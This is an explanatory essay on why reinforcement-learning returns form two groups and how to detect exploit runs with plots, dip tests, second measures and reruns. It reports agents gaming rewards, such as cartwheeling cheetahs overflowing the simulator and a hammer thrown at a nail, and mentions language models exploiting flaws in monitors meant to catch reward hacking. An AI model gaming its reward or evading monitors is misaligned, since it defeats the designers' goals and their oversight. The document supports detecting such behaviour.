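If the two groups are tight, one standard deviation is about $\sqrt{w(1-w)}\,(m_2-m_1)$, where $w$ is the fraction of runs in one group. The centre of that group is $(1-w)(m_2-m_1)$ from the mean. When $w$ is less than one half, this distance is more than one standard deviation, so the usual range of one standard deviation around the mean misses the centre of the smaller group. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood saw this with PPO on the pendulum task where 30% of runs failed, and the range did not reach the failures. The average learning curve on that task was also misleading, because it followed a path that no individual run had taken.

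### How common two groups are

Only about 32% of the return distributions in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments were compatible with a bell curve. We don't know how many of the rest had two peaks, because Tanaka and Mahmood sorted the shapes by eye into roughly bell-shaped, lopsided with one peak, and two-peaked, but did not report how many were of each kind. Some tasks were also too hard for PPO, whose 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000 on 26 of the 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Returns crowded against zero can't spread downwards, so their distributions tend to be lopsided whether or not there are two groups.

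Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, did count peaks. They drew 128 settings of each algorithm's hyperparameters (values such as the learning rate, which the researcher chooses before training) and trained each setting with five seeds. They then applied a "folding" test to the returns. The test folds a distribution around a point, so that values on one side land on top of values on the other. If there are two separate groups, folding reduces the variance a great deal. These are the shares of settings that the test classed as having one peak or several, with the remainder unclassified:

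| Algorithm and task | One peak, first phase | Several peaks, first phase | One peak, last phase | Several peaks, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN on Cartpole | 20% | 41% | 16% | 60% |
| SAC on Hopper | 20% | 49% | 8% | 61% |
| PPO on BipedalWalker | 13% | 67% | 9% | 80% |

(The paper's text gives 49% instead of 60% for DQN's last phase.) These numbers are weak evidence about normal practice. Five seeds are very few for judging the shape of a distribution. The learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, a range that includes many values no one would choose. After the first phase, every agent started from the previous phase's best policy, so the later figures don't describe complete runs from scratch.

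Experiments on small tasks with many seeds are easier to interpret. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It reports that most agents finished near −450 and some near −250, with a mean of about −425. If both groups were tightly clustered, that mean would imply that about one run in eight was in the better group. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, also found two peaks on Mountain Car in 100 runs of Q-learning, the method DQN is based on. Their own algorithm, QRC, had one narrow peak on the same task. So whether two peaks appear depends on both the algorithm and the task, and the two-peaked DDPG histogram that Colas and colleagues noticed was not an isolated case. Nobody seems to have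 a good estimate of how often the pattern occurs across the field.

### When only the share changes

In the Cartpole study, Patterson and colleagues also trained DQN on PuddleWorld with several step sizes (how far each update moves the network's weights). Returns always formed one group around −600 and another around −200. Smaller steps put more runs in the −200 group but did not raise the returns within that group.

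The most detailed study of how such a share changes is about language models rather than reinforcement learning. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the seeds split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not. As the models grew, the share of seeds with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the mean, but the most common result jumped from low to high.

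The mixture explains the jump. If both groups have the same spread and are well separated, the most common result is the centre of the larger group. When $p$ goes from 0.45 to 0.55, the most common result moves from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, while the mean rises by only a tenth of that distance. Researchers who train one model of each size will usually get a result from the larger group, so they are likely to see a sudden breakthrough where the probability has barely changed.

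Some of the change really was sudden. No single-layer model could do the longer sums, and a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers (or, in the experiments on width, at two attention heads per layer). But most seeds still failed at those sizes. On a counting task, average accuracy even fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

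Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the two groups were an artefact of all-or-nothing marking, under which a sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure. They replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error and still found two groups. They then tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights 80 times and trained the model further each time. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training text, some versions scored close to 0% on a multiple-choice exam because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. When these questions made up more than 20% of the text, all 80 versions learned the format.

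Their experiment on grammar is the closest to the problem of hidden strategies. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. On test sentences that separate the rules, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the other. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models formed a single group around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. An average of 70% could thus come from models that are all inconsistent, or from a population in which 70% follow the correct rule perfectly and the rest follow the other. The researchers could match scores to strategies only because they had designed a test that separated the rules, which the training examples did not.

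### Runs that never learn

The simplest explanation for a group of low returns is that those runs learned nothing useful. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained an algorithm related to DDPG that learns from camera images, using 40 seeds on each of five tasks known for variable results. On a walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those had still not improved after 1,000. The other runs had fairly consistent returns.

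Bjorck and colleagues then looked for the cause. The task itself was forgiving: when they replaced some of a trained agent's actions with random ones, its return declined gradually and did not collapse. Starting with a vision network that had already learned to process the images didn't help much either. What they did find was that the failed agents kept pushing every joint almost as hard as possible. The policy network passes its raw output $z$ through the function $\tanh z$, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of this function is

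$$\frac{d}{dz}\tanh z = 1 - \tanh^2 z$$

At an action of 0.99 the slope is only 0.02, and at 0.999 it is 0.002. Learning depends on this slope, so an agent that always acts near the limit receives almost no signal about how to change. All the runs seemed to start in this state, and most escaped. Limiting the size of the numbers that feed into the last layer worked surprisingly well. Together with other fixes, it cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value. Much of the low group therefore came from a fixable flaw in the training method.

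Other algorithms fail about as often. Irpan ran a working program ten times on Pendulum, one of the easiest control tasks, and three runs failed. The reward in that task rises steadily as the pendulum gets closer to upright, so there was no obvious point where learning would get stuck.

"Failed" describes an agent's score, not its behavior. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a grid world with a cliff, some DQN agents got permanently stuck in a corner and others learned to jump off the cliff immediately. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and kept collecting penalties until the episode was cut off.

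The scoring rules can also make a group of low returns look tighter than it is. Mountain Car subtracts one point per step, and the common version ends an episode after 200 steps. Every agent that doesn't reach the goal by then scores exactly −200, whether it would have needed 210 steps or would never have arrived. In *RLDISCOVER*, both failed runs of the new program and all ten runs of the baseline scored exactly −200. With a longer limit, the same agents' returns might have formed a long tail instead of a peak.

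### The cheetah on its back

A run can also learn something and then get stuck with it. Irpan shows a video of a HalfCheetah, trained with an algorithm called Normalized Advantage Function, that moves forward while lying on its back. His best guess at how this happened goes as follows:

1. While acting at random, the agent found that falling forward earned more than standing still.
2. It repeated this until it fell forward consistently.
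3. It then found that one strong push turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more, and this became a habit too.
4. From then on, every episode soon put the cheetah on its back. Learning to wriggle forward from there was easier than learning to get up and run.

Each step raised the return, so a learning curve would have shown steady progress. But the cheetah ended at a local optimum. Running on its feet would have produced a higher return, but it would have had to give up the flip before it could learn to run.

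Researchers who have worked with these bodies treat being upside down as a trap. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a modified HalfCheetah task and labels the state irreversible once the body has tipped by more than 120 degrees. The agent can then ask for a reset, which puts it back on its feet. For Ant, a four-legged body, *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) changes the rules to end an episode only after one second upside down, which gives the ant a chance to recover. The standard HalfCheetah task has no such rule.

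Irpan's video is good evidence that the strategy exists, but it shows one run, and he gives neither its return nor the number of other runs that ended the same way. If a fifth of the agents slid slowly on their backs and the rest ran, the sliders' returns would form a separate peak below the others. If the sliders moved nearly as fast as the runners, the returns would form a single peak despite the two strategies.

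### How early chance events fix a strategy

Both kinds of failure involve the cascading effect that Nagarajan and colleagues described. In Irpan's view, a policy that happens to find good examples early learns much faster, while one that doesn't find them in time becomes increasingly confident that any change will fail.

An agent may need to take several unusual actions in a row to abandon a learned behavior. Irpan describes a two-jointed arm, in a task called Reacher, that spun at full speed instead of moving to its target. To stop spinning, it would have had to brake for several steps. If the agent brakes by chance on one step in ten, and benefits only from braking five steps in a row, the chance of starting such a run at any given moment is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. As the agent learns to spin more consistently, it brakes less often, and the chance shrinks further.

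Irpan blames the initial weights for the spinning arm. Bjorck and colleagues tested whether initial weights determine if a run succeeds. On each of five tasks, they made ten pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same initial weights and the same first batch of random experience, but all later random numbers differed. If some starting points made success more likely, the two runs should have tended to succeed or fail together, but the correlation between their scores was close to zero.

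Ten pairs per task are too few to rule out a small effect, and other algorithms may be more sensitive to how they start. Still, the chance events that mattered in this experiment seem to have come during training, in the agent's exploratory actions and in the stored experiences sampled for each update. A researcher probably can't tell from an untrained network which group its run will join.

### Late discovery

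Some runs in a low group may only need more time. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of finding a better strategy in every 100,000 steps. The share that has found it after $k$ such periods is

$$p = 1 - 0.95^k$$

After one million steps, 40% of the runs would be in the upper group, and after five million, 92% would. The distribution of returns would have one peak early in training, then two, then nearly a single peak again. A paper that stopped training at one million steps might report that the algorithm was unreliable when it was only slow to learn.

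Bjorck and colleagues show two runs on the walking task that made no progress for some time and then learned. Most runs learned in the first half of training. If every run had the same chance of discovery at every moment, most of the rest should have learned in the second half. Most of them did not, which suggests that they were stuck.

How a study computes returns affects where runs that find the good strategy late fall in the distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood average each run's return over all of training, so a run that finds the good strategy halfway through gets roughly half the score of one that finds it immediately. Late runs then fill the gap between the peaks. When Tanaka and Mahmood used only the last 100,000 steps, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of SAC's runs grew from 20% to 25% of the possible range, averaged over 21 tasks.

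### Losing a good strategy

A low group can include runs that did well earlier in training. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on exploration, describes a "gradient cliff" in HalfCheetah, where a cheetah that runs too fast may fall, so the return drops suddenly just beyond the best policies. An update that makes a fast cheetah slightly faster can therefore ruin its return. If training stops soon after, the run falls in the low group.

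Learning can also become unstable. Patterson, White and White explain that the most widely used methods for estimating values can diverge when they combine a neural network with off-policy experience. The estimates then move away from the true values, and a policy that relies on them may get worse.

These mechanisms are plausible, but neither paper counts how many runs succeeded and then collapsed. A learning curve for each run would make the count easy, because it would show the earlier high returns that distinguish a collapsed run from one that never learned. Scoring each run by its best evaluation would hide the collapse.

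### An exploit in the upper group

In all the cases so far, the upper group did what the designer wanted, or at least came closer to it. An exploit can reverse this. If some runs of the boat-racing game collected power-ups in a loop and others learned to race, the racing runs would be the lower group, and a researcher trying to explain why they had "failed" would be studying the runs that did what the designer wanted.

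Irpan also repeats a second-hand story about a simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, which wasn't fixed to the floor. The arm learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target happened to land next to the arm. An exploit that depends on such a coincidence might well appear in some runs and not in others. But Irpan hadn't seen a video, and neither this example nor the boat comes with a count of runs.

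Exploits can also end up in the lower group when they are local optima. The robot arm that tipped a toy brick over collected part of the reward for lifting it, but presumably less than an arm that stacked the brick. In another of Irpan's anecdotes, an agent learning to cross a room walked out of bounds because ending the episode with nothing was better than staying and risking penalties. An agent that crossed the room would have scored higher.

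### How often the cause is an exploit

Irpan considers poor local optima much more common than reward hacking, by which he means a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. Runs that found such a solution would form an upper group. If he is right, someone who sees two peaks and knows nothing else should assume that the lower group is stuck in poor local optima.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that in 95 of 100 two-peaked distributions the lower group has failed or got stuck, and in the other five the upper group uses an exploit. The two peaks themselves don't favour either explanation, so the chance of an exploit is 5%. Now suppose the researcher notices a further clue that is four times as common in the exploit cases. The chance rises to

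$$\frac{4 \times 5}{4 \times 5 + 95} \approx 17\%$$

An exploit is still unlikely, but it may now be worth watching a few agents from the upper group.

The base rate is unknown. Irpan's statement sums up his experience up to 2018, mostly with simulated robots and games, and he did not count cases. It may also understate the number of exploits, because people investigate low returns more than high ones. If a cheetah scores well through a simulator error, its score may go straight into the results table without anyone watching it run.

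The rate surely depends on the task too. Many people have trained agents on HalfCheetah or Pendulum, so someone would probably have noticed an easy exploit. Irpan's stories of exploits come largely from people who had just written their own reward. In one, a robot hand was supposed to hammer in a nail but punched it in with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. A rate of 5% may be much too low for a reward that nobody has tested yet.

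## Using return distributions to find exploit runs

Two peaks in a return distribution are only weak evidence of an exploit, because runs that fail or get stuck can produce the same shape. An upper group of runs that scores far higher than expected is better evidence, and following it up takes little effort.

### The cartwheeling cheetahs

The best-documented example is in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021). The paper compares four automatic ways of choosing the settings of an algorithm called PETS, such as the learning rate and how many steps ahead it plans. PETS learns to predict how a body will move and then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

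On HalfCheetah, many of the tuned agents learned to run and finished with returns around 10,000. Others learned to roll, turning one cartwheel after another, and built up far more speed than they could by running. In the most successful search, the top five agents had an average return of about 50,000, which corresponds to an average speed of about 180 km/h, compared with 36 km/h for the runners. Some agents went so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow. The paper attributes this to a bug that lets forward speed grow without limit.

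The paper's introduction lists the agent that broke the simulator among its achievements. The team's later blog post, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), describes the cartwheel as exploitative, but also as a sign that existing algorithms had untapped potential. Both views are reasonable, because cartwheeling is unintended but might be possible under the simulator's normal physics, while the overflow is plainly an error. The paper doesn't report how much of the 50,000 came from each.

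Zhang and colleagues also don't count the cartwheeling runs. The closest figure comes from their plotting rule, which ended a curve once a third of the agents in that population had quit with the overflow error. They mark the HalfCheetah curves that ended this way. In a population of 40, a third would be at least 13 or 14 agents, but this doesn't show how often a fresh run discovers the cartwheel. The agents had different hyperparameters, and the search that reached 50,000 used population-based training, which replaces the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth every five episodes, so one cartwheeling agent could soon become several.

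A variant of that search periodically replaced struggling agents with better ones from earlier in training. When it tuned the planning settings, it produced no cartwheelers. Agents learn to cartwheel by stumbling and falling, which lowers their return at first, so the variant removed them before they could turn a fall into a roll. All its agents learned to run fast instead.

Other well-known cases rarely come with a count of runs either. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter reported in 2018 that one of their agents had triggered a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that gave it close to a million points. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on the cheetah result, suggests that researchers can be so pleased when a program solves a task that they overlook how little sense the solution makes.

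A researcher who wanted to catch such agents deliberately could work through six steps:

1. Keep the score of every run.
2. Plot the runs individually.
3. Test whether the scores have more than one peak.
4. Watch agents from each group.
5. Compare the returns with a second measure of the intended task.
6. Repair the suspected flaw, train again, and see whether the upper group disappears.

### Keeping and plotting every run

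The trained agent, its settings and the return of each test episode are worth saving along with the final score, even for runs that crashed. If an agent breaks the simulator, its return may not be a valid number, and a script that drops invalid numbers will delete the most extreme exploits.

Reporting only the best runs can also make a rare exploit look common. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce published results for SAC on HalfCheetah. The curves came closer to the original when the researchers kept only the best five of 30 seeds, which they call bad practice and did only for the reproduction. If 10% of runs found a high-scoring exploit, 30 runs would contain three exploit runs on average, and those three would be among the best five. Zhang and colleagues' plots of their top five agents could mislead readers in the same way.

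The simplest useful plot has one dot per run, on an axis long enough to include the highest score. Histograms with wide bins can put a lone exploit run in the same bar as runs with similar scores.

The returns of individual episodes are worth plotting separately. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games, using three algorithms with ten seeds each, and then had every agent play 100 games. On Space Invaders, the distribution of scores had two peaks when they combined all ten seeds. On Q*bert, the distribution had two peaks for individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm. The mean Q*bert score, 2,425, was among the scores that agents got least often.

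Averaging each run's episodes would hide an exploit that the agent rarely uses. Suppose an agent normally scores 5,000 but uses an exploit worth 20,000 in one episode out of 100. Its average is 5,150, which looks ordinary, but a plot of the 100 scores would show one dot far from the rest. Running more episodes takes little compute because it requires no further training.

### Testing for more than one peak

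The usual test is Hartigan's dip test. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measured how far a set of values is from the closest distribution with a single peak. Let $\hat{F}(x)$ be the fraction of runs that score at most $x$, and let $U(x)$ be the same curve for a single-peaked distribution. The dip is

$$D = \min_{U}\,\max_x \left|\hat{F}(x) - U(x)\right|$$

The curve $U$ gets steeper up to the peak of its distribution and flatter after it. If the runs form two separate groups, $\hat{F}$ rises, levels off and rises again, and the curve of a single-peaked distribution can't follow it closely. The p-value comes from comparing $D$ with the dips of random samples from a flat distribution, which is the hardest single-peaked case to tell apart from two peaks.

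To see what this means for a rare exploit, suppose $k$ of $n$ runs form a tight group far above the others. Across the gap, $\hat{F}$ is level at $1 - k/n$, and then it jumps to 1. The best that $U$ can do is pass halfway between those two levels, which leaves a distance of

$$D \approx \frac{k}{2n}$$

With one exploit run, this is $1/(2n)$. According to the manual for a widely used version of the test, Maechler and Ringach (2025), in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, that is also the smallest value the dip can take. One exploit run therefore can't make the test significant, however high it scores. These are the approximate numbers of exploit runs it would take:

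| Runs | Dip needed for p < 0.05 | Exploit runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 11 |

If a strategy arises in 5% of runs, a set of 100 runs has only about a 1% chance of containing 11 or more that use it.

The table assumes two tight groups. Broader groups must also be far apart for the test to detect them. In an example from Maechler and Ringach, two groups of 50 values have centres three standard deviations apart, and the test usually finds no significant second peak. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, ran simulations with 250 to 2,000 values, far more than most reinforcement learning studies have. For bell-shaped groups, the test needed a separation of about three standard deviations if the groups were equal, five if the smaller group held 10% of the values, and seven if it held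 5%. Even with 31,000 values in total, two equal groups in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart, although a dip between the peaks exists from 2 onwards.

The dip test is also unreliable on very small samples. With three runs or fewer, the dip is always at its minimum, so the test cannot detect more than one peak. With four values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, Maechler and Ringach's program returns a p-value of 0. Exact ties, such as the −200 scored by every failed run on Mountain Car, could therefore make a handful of runs look like overwhelming evidence of more than one peak.

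One alternative to the dip test is Silverman's test, which smooths the distribution until only one peak is left and counts unusually heavy smoothing as evidence of several peaks. The statisticians Cheng and Hall considered the standard dip test very conservative and generally weaker than Silverman's, and worked out a correction. Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein (2016), in *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation*, compared the two tests on simulated data, using the distances between pairs of points. When the data were one group plus a few outliers, the dip test treated them as a single group and Silverman's test did not. Silverman's test is probably the better choice for finding rare exploits, because the outliers may be exactly the runs that matter, but it produces more false alarms, and many statisticians would count its sensitivity to outliers against it.

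### A 2026 rule for claiming two groups

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) train several agents together on tasks that mix cooperation and competition. If the returns of different seeds look two-peaked, they run the dip test and claim two groups only if p is below 0.05. They consider ten returns enough to use the test and 16 comfortable.

On one task, the average returns of four algorithms were 59% to 93% lower in a ten-seed extension than in the original seven seeds. The returns seemed to form one cluster around 3,000 and another above 40,000, with nothing between them. Three of the algorithms were multi-agent relatives of DDPG. With 16 returns per algorithm, a statistical test supported two groups for MATD3 (p = 0.0036) and MADDPG (p = 0.0050), but not for M3DDPG (p = 0.35). In another experiment, with 30 seeds, two groups were suspected, but the idea was withdrawn after a test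 gave p = 0.88.

The test is a good safeguard against reading too much into a histogram, but Pant and Yu's use of it has two weaknesses. They pooled runs trained on different versions of the reward to get 16 returns, so the reward rather than the seed might explain the gap. They also describe M3DDPG's returns as having a single peak with high variance, but a non-significant result from 16 runs can't establish that there is only one peak.

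The rule also applies only to what researchers publish. A researcher searching for exploits should keep looking even if the dip test isn't significant, since watching the highest-scoring agent takes a minute. A significant result doesn't identify the behaviour either. Pant and Yu audited behaviour by applying fixed actions to the tasks, so their audit doesn't show what the trained agents in either cluster were doing.

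### How many runs it takes to see a rare exploit

No plot or test can reveal an exploit that didn't occur in any of the runs. If a strategy arises in a fraction $p$ of runs, each run misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Fraction of runs with the strategy | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
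|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | over 99% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99% | 14 |

The last column is $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ rounded up, or roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small. For a strategy that appears in 5% of runs, 93 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice, which would make it harder to dismiss as a fluke.

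The fraction $p$ applies only to one algorithm, with one group of settings, on one task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, whether agents learned to cartwheel depended heavily on how the search chose and changed their hyperparameters. A hundred runs with the default settings might therefore be a poor guide to what happens after tuning. The formula also requires independent runs, so agents that copy each other during training don't count as separate runs.

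### Watching agents and choosing a second measure

After plotting the returns, researchers should watch the highest-scoring agents first, then a few chosen at random from each group, because a group can contain more than one strategy. If half of a large upper group uses an exploit, watching one randomly chosen agent will miss it half the time, and watching three will miss it about 12% of the time. Researchers should include the lower group because it may contain the only agents that do what the designer wanted.

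Watching runs works better alongside a measure of the intended task that isn't part of the reward. For HalfCheetah, this could be the share of time the body spends upside down, and for the boat race, the number of laps completed. Simulator warnings also help. According to Lambert and colleagues, the log from the broken cheetah runs contained a warning that the simulation was unstable, with an infinite or huge acceleration about 40 seconds in.

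Plotting return against time spent upside down can show more than either measure alone. Running cheetahs would have a high return and spend little time upside down, while cheetahs that slide on their backs would be upside down nearly all the time. The two groups would be far apart on the plot even if their returns were identical.

The second measure stays useful only as long as agents don't train on it. *Steering RL Training* tested ways to stop language models from gaming their rewards on coding tasks, and it reports examples of a model learning to exploit flaws in the monitors meant to catch this. A researcher who adds "time upright" to the cheetah's reward will need another measure to check the result.

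### Repairing the flaw and training again

The easiest way to test a suspected flaw is to fix it and rerun the already trained agents. MuJoCo calculates motion in small time steps, and shorter steps usually reduce numerical error. If shorter steps made the cartwheelers' scores fall sharply but barely changed the runners' scores, the high returns probably depended on the error. If the cartwheelers stayed fast, their gait would work under the simulated physics, and the designer would have to decide whether to allow it. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test like this.

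Replaying the runners matters because any change to the simulator can lower the score of an agent that trained without it. If the runners' scores also drop, a drop in the cartwheelers' scores is weak evidence that they relied on an exploit.

Training from scratch in the repaired simulator answers another question, which is whether agents still find a way into the upper group. This takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose three of 20 runs used the exploit before the repair. If the true rate was 15% and the repair did nothing, five new runs would still contain no exploit 44% of the time. Even 20 new runs without an exploit would be inconclusive. If the repair made no difference, the chance that all three exploit runs would fall in the original 20 is

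$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{40}{3}} = \frac{1140}{9880} \approx 0.12$$

It takes 33 clean runs to bring this below 0.05. *Steering RL Training* similarly concluded from experience that multiple seeds are critical for judging how well an intervention against reward hacking works.

If a new group of high-scoring runs appears after the repair, those runs may be exploiting a different flaw, so the new scores need the same checks as the old ones.

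### How much suspicion a high second peak deserves

This example uses invented numbers. In 20 of 1,000 experiments, each with many runs of one algorithm on one task, some runs found an exploit. A "high second peak" means an upper group of runs that score well above the best return previously reported for the task.

| What the researcher sees | Experiments with an exploit | Experiments without one | Chance of an exploit |
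|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Two peaks of any kind | 10 | 294 | 3% |
| A high second peak | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| A high second peak, and the upper group does badly on the second measure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| No high second peak | 12 | 960 | 1.2% |

An ordinary second peak barely changes the probability of an exploit. A high one raises it from 2% to 29%, which is easily enough to justify watching some agents, though a legitimate explanation is still more likely. The second measure provides most of the remaining evidence. Not finding a high second peak is only weak evidence against an exploit, because 12 of the 20 exploits in this example don't produce one.

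The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If only five experiments in 1,000 involved an exploit and the other rates stayed the same, about 9% of the experiments with a high second peak would involve an exploit.

The numbers have to be invented because no published study seems to have measured how well two peaks in a return distribution predict exploits. Some people already use the idea. *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for a training monitor, treats two clusters of rewards as a sign that the agent may be gaming its reward function. The monitor also raises an alarm when reward variance climbs far above its level early in training. But it compares individual samples within one run, not the final scores of many runs.

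*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari and MuJoCo tasks. Testing how well a second peak in the return distribution indicates an exploit would take a similar effort, but with whole runs instead of episodes. Researchers would have to train many runs on tasks with and without known flaws, label each run's strategy by watching it, and count how often the two-peaked distributions contained exploits.

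### Exploits that leave no second peak

If every run finds the same exploit, the scores form a single peak, and a narrow peak may even make the algorithm look dependable. The spread of the scores cannot reveal the exploit, so the researcher needs an outside reference, such as a human score or a limit on what is physically plausible. For example, a simulated cheetah that averages 180 km/h is suspicious even if every run reaches that speed.

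An exploit can also yield about the same return as the intended strategy, so that runs of both kinds form a single peak. If the exploit yields a somewhat higher return, the two groups may still overlap too much for the dip test to detect more than one peak, especially when one group is small.

Caps on the score can also hide exploit runs. On the DeepMind Control Suite, an agent that earns the full 1,000 by exploiting a flaw may score only slightly higher than a skilled agent with 980. Capping normalised Atari scores hides runaway scores unless researchers also keep the raw numbers.

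DQN clips rewards during training, so a bug that gives a million points at once is worth no more to the agent than a single point, and the agent has little reason to seek it out. If the agent triggers the bug anyway, the reported game score will still include the full million points.

### Second peaks without an exploit

Most false alarms probably occur when a return distribution has two peaks for an ordinary reason, usually that some runs never learned, as when PPO failed on the pendulum task in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A researcher can quickly rule out this kind of alarm by checking whether the higher-scoring runs have normal returns for the task.

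A group of runs with unusually high returns is harder to dismiss, but it can be a real discovery. If most runs of an algorithm produce agents that walk and a few produce agents that sprint, the sprinting agents may beat every published score without exploiting anything. Hyperparameter tuning makes this more likely, since it can find settings that work much better than the ones researchers had been using. Researchers can only distinguish such a discovery from an exploit by examining the agents' behaviour.

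Some second peaks come from how researchers pool their data. Pooling runs with different rewards, hyperparameters or software versions can create two groups even if runs with the same setup behave alike. Pooling episodes can also create two groups when each agent has good and bad games, as with A2C on Q*bert. Clary and colleagues didn't see that pattern in Q*bert agents trained with the other two algorithms, so they thought the game itself was an unlikely cause. Colouring each dot by run and by setup usually exposes these cases.

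The choice of test also matters. In Freeman and Dale's simulations, the dip test never indicated two groups when there was only one, but it missed more than a third of the samples that had two. A common alternative is to fit one bell curve and then two, and keep whichever model fits better after a penalty for complexity. This method indicated two groups in 81% of the samples that had only one. Many of those samples were skewed, as returns often are, and a second bell curve can fit a long tail as well as a separate group of runs.

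## Counting strategies across runs

A few studies of simulated bodies and games have come close to counting the strategies their agents learned, but none published the numbers. Some recent studies of language models do count strategies, because a language model leaves a written record of what it did.

### Humanoids that hop, walk backwards and swirl

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) looked for the simplest method that could solve the MuJoCo tasks. They settled on augmented random search, which uses no neural network. The agent multiplies its observations by a table of weights to get its actions. In each round, the program tries small random changes to the weights in both directions, measures the returns, and moves the weights towards the changes that did better. This takes so little computation that they could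 train each of six bodies with 100 seeds. Half of the Humanoid runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes on a single machine with 48 processors.

On some seeds, the Humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. The reward depends on speed in one direction of the simulated world, whichever way the body faces, so walking backwards gets the same reward as walking forwards at the same speed. Mania and colleagues found these gaits on seeds where training was slow, and took them as a reason to evaluate algorithms on many seeds.

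In the NeurIPS version of *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht list among their contributions a measurement of how often the method finds inferior gaits. But they plot percentiles of return and don't say how many Humanoids moved in each way. About 70% of runs succeeded on every body except Walker2d, where 20% did. A reader can't tell from these results whether one Humanoid in 100 hopped or 25 did.

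The same paper shows that an agent can earn a high return on this task with little or no movement. Standing still earns about 5,000, and falling forward at the very end can earn slightly more. Earlier researchers had used returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success, but an agent could pass the first without taking a step and the second by moving at about 0.2 metres per second. Mania and colleagues used 6,000. They also removed the bonus for staying upright during training, because it had led their own method to policies that stood still. An agent has to move to reach 6,000, but the threshold doesn't distinguish hopping from walking.

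Mania and colleagues also warned that it is hard to judge from simulations alone whether one algorithm is better than another, since one might be exploiting peculiarities of the simulator. The NeurIPS version omits this sentence from its corresponding list of suggestions. The highest Walker2d return in their own table, 11,389, is worth checking. The task awards one point per step for staying upright and the rest for speed, so this agent averaged more than 10 metres per second, about as fast as a world-class sprinter over 100 metres. That speed could come from an excellent gait or a simulator error, and the table doesn't describe how the agent moved.

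### Equal returns, different behaviour

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied how much a single further training update can change an agent. They trained PPO, TD3 and SAC with 20 seeds each and saved ten copies of the policy during every run, 600 policies in all. They then applied 1,000 alternative updates to each policy, one at a time, and measured the return $Y$ after each. As a measure of fragility, they used the share of updates that cut the return to less than half of its most common value:

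$$\text{LTP} = P\left[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(Y)\,\right]$$

Policies with about the same average return differed widely on this measure. Some almost never failed, while others failed after up to about 10% of updates.

The difference was sometimes visible, as in two SAC policies for Hopper that had similar returns. One hopped upright and steadily, while the other had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to end in a fall. A failing agent usually earned reward at the same rate as a successful one until it took a false step. In walking tasks, the body then fell and the episode ended. HalfCheetah instead got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing, though it sometimes recovered.

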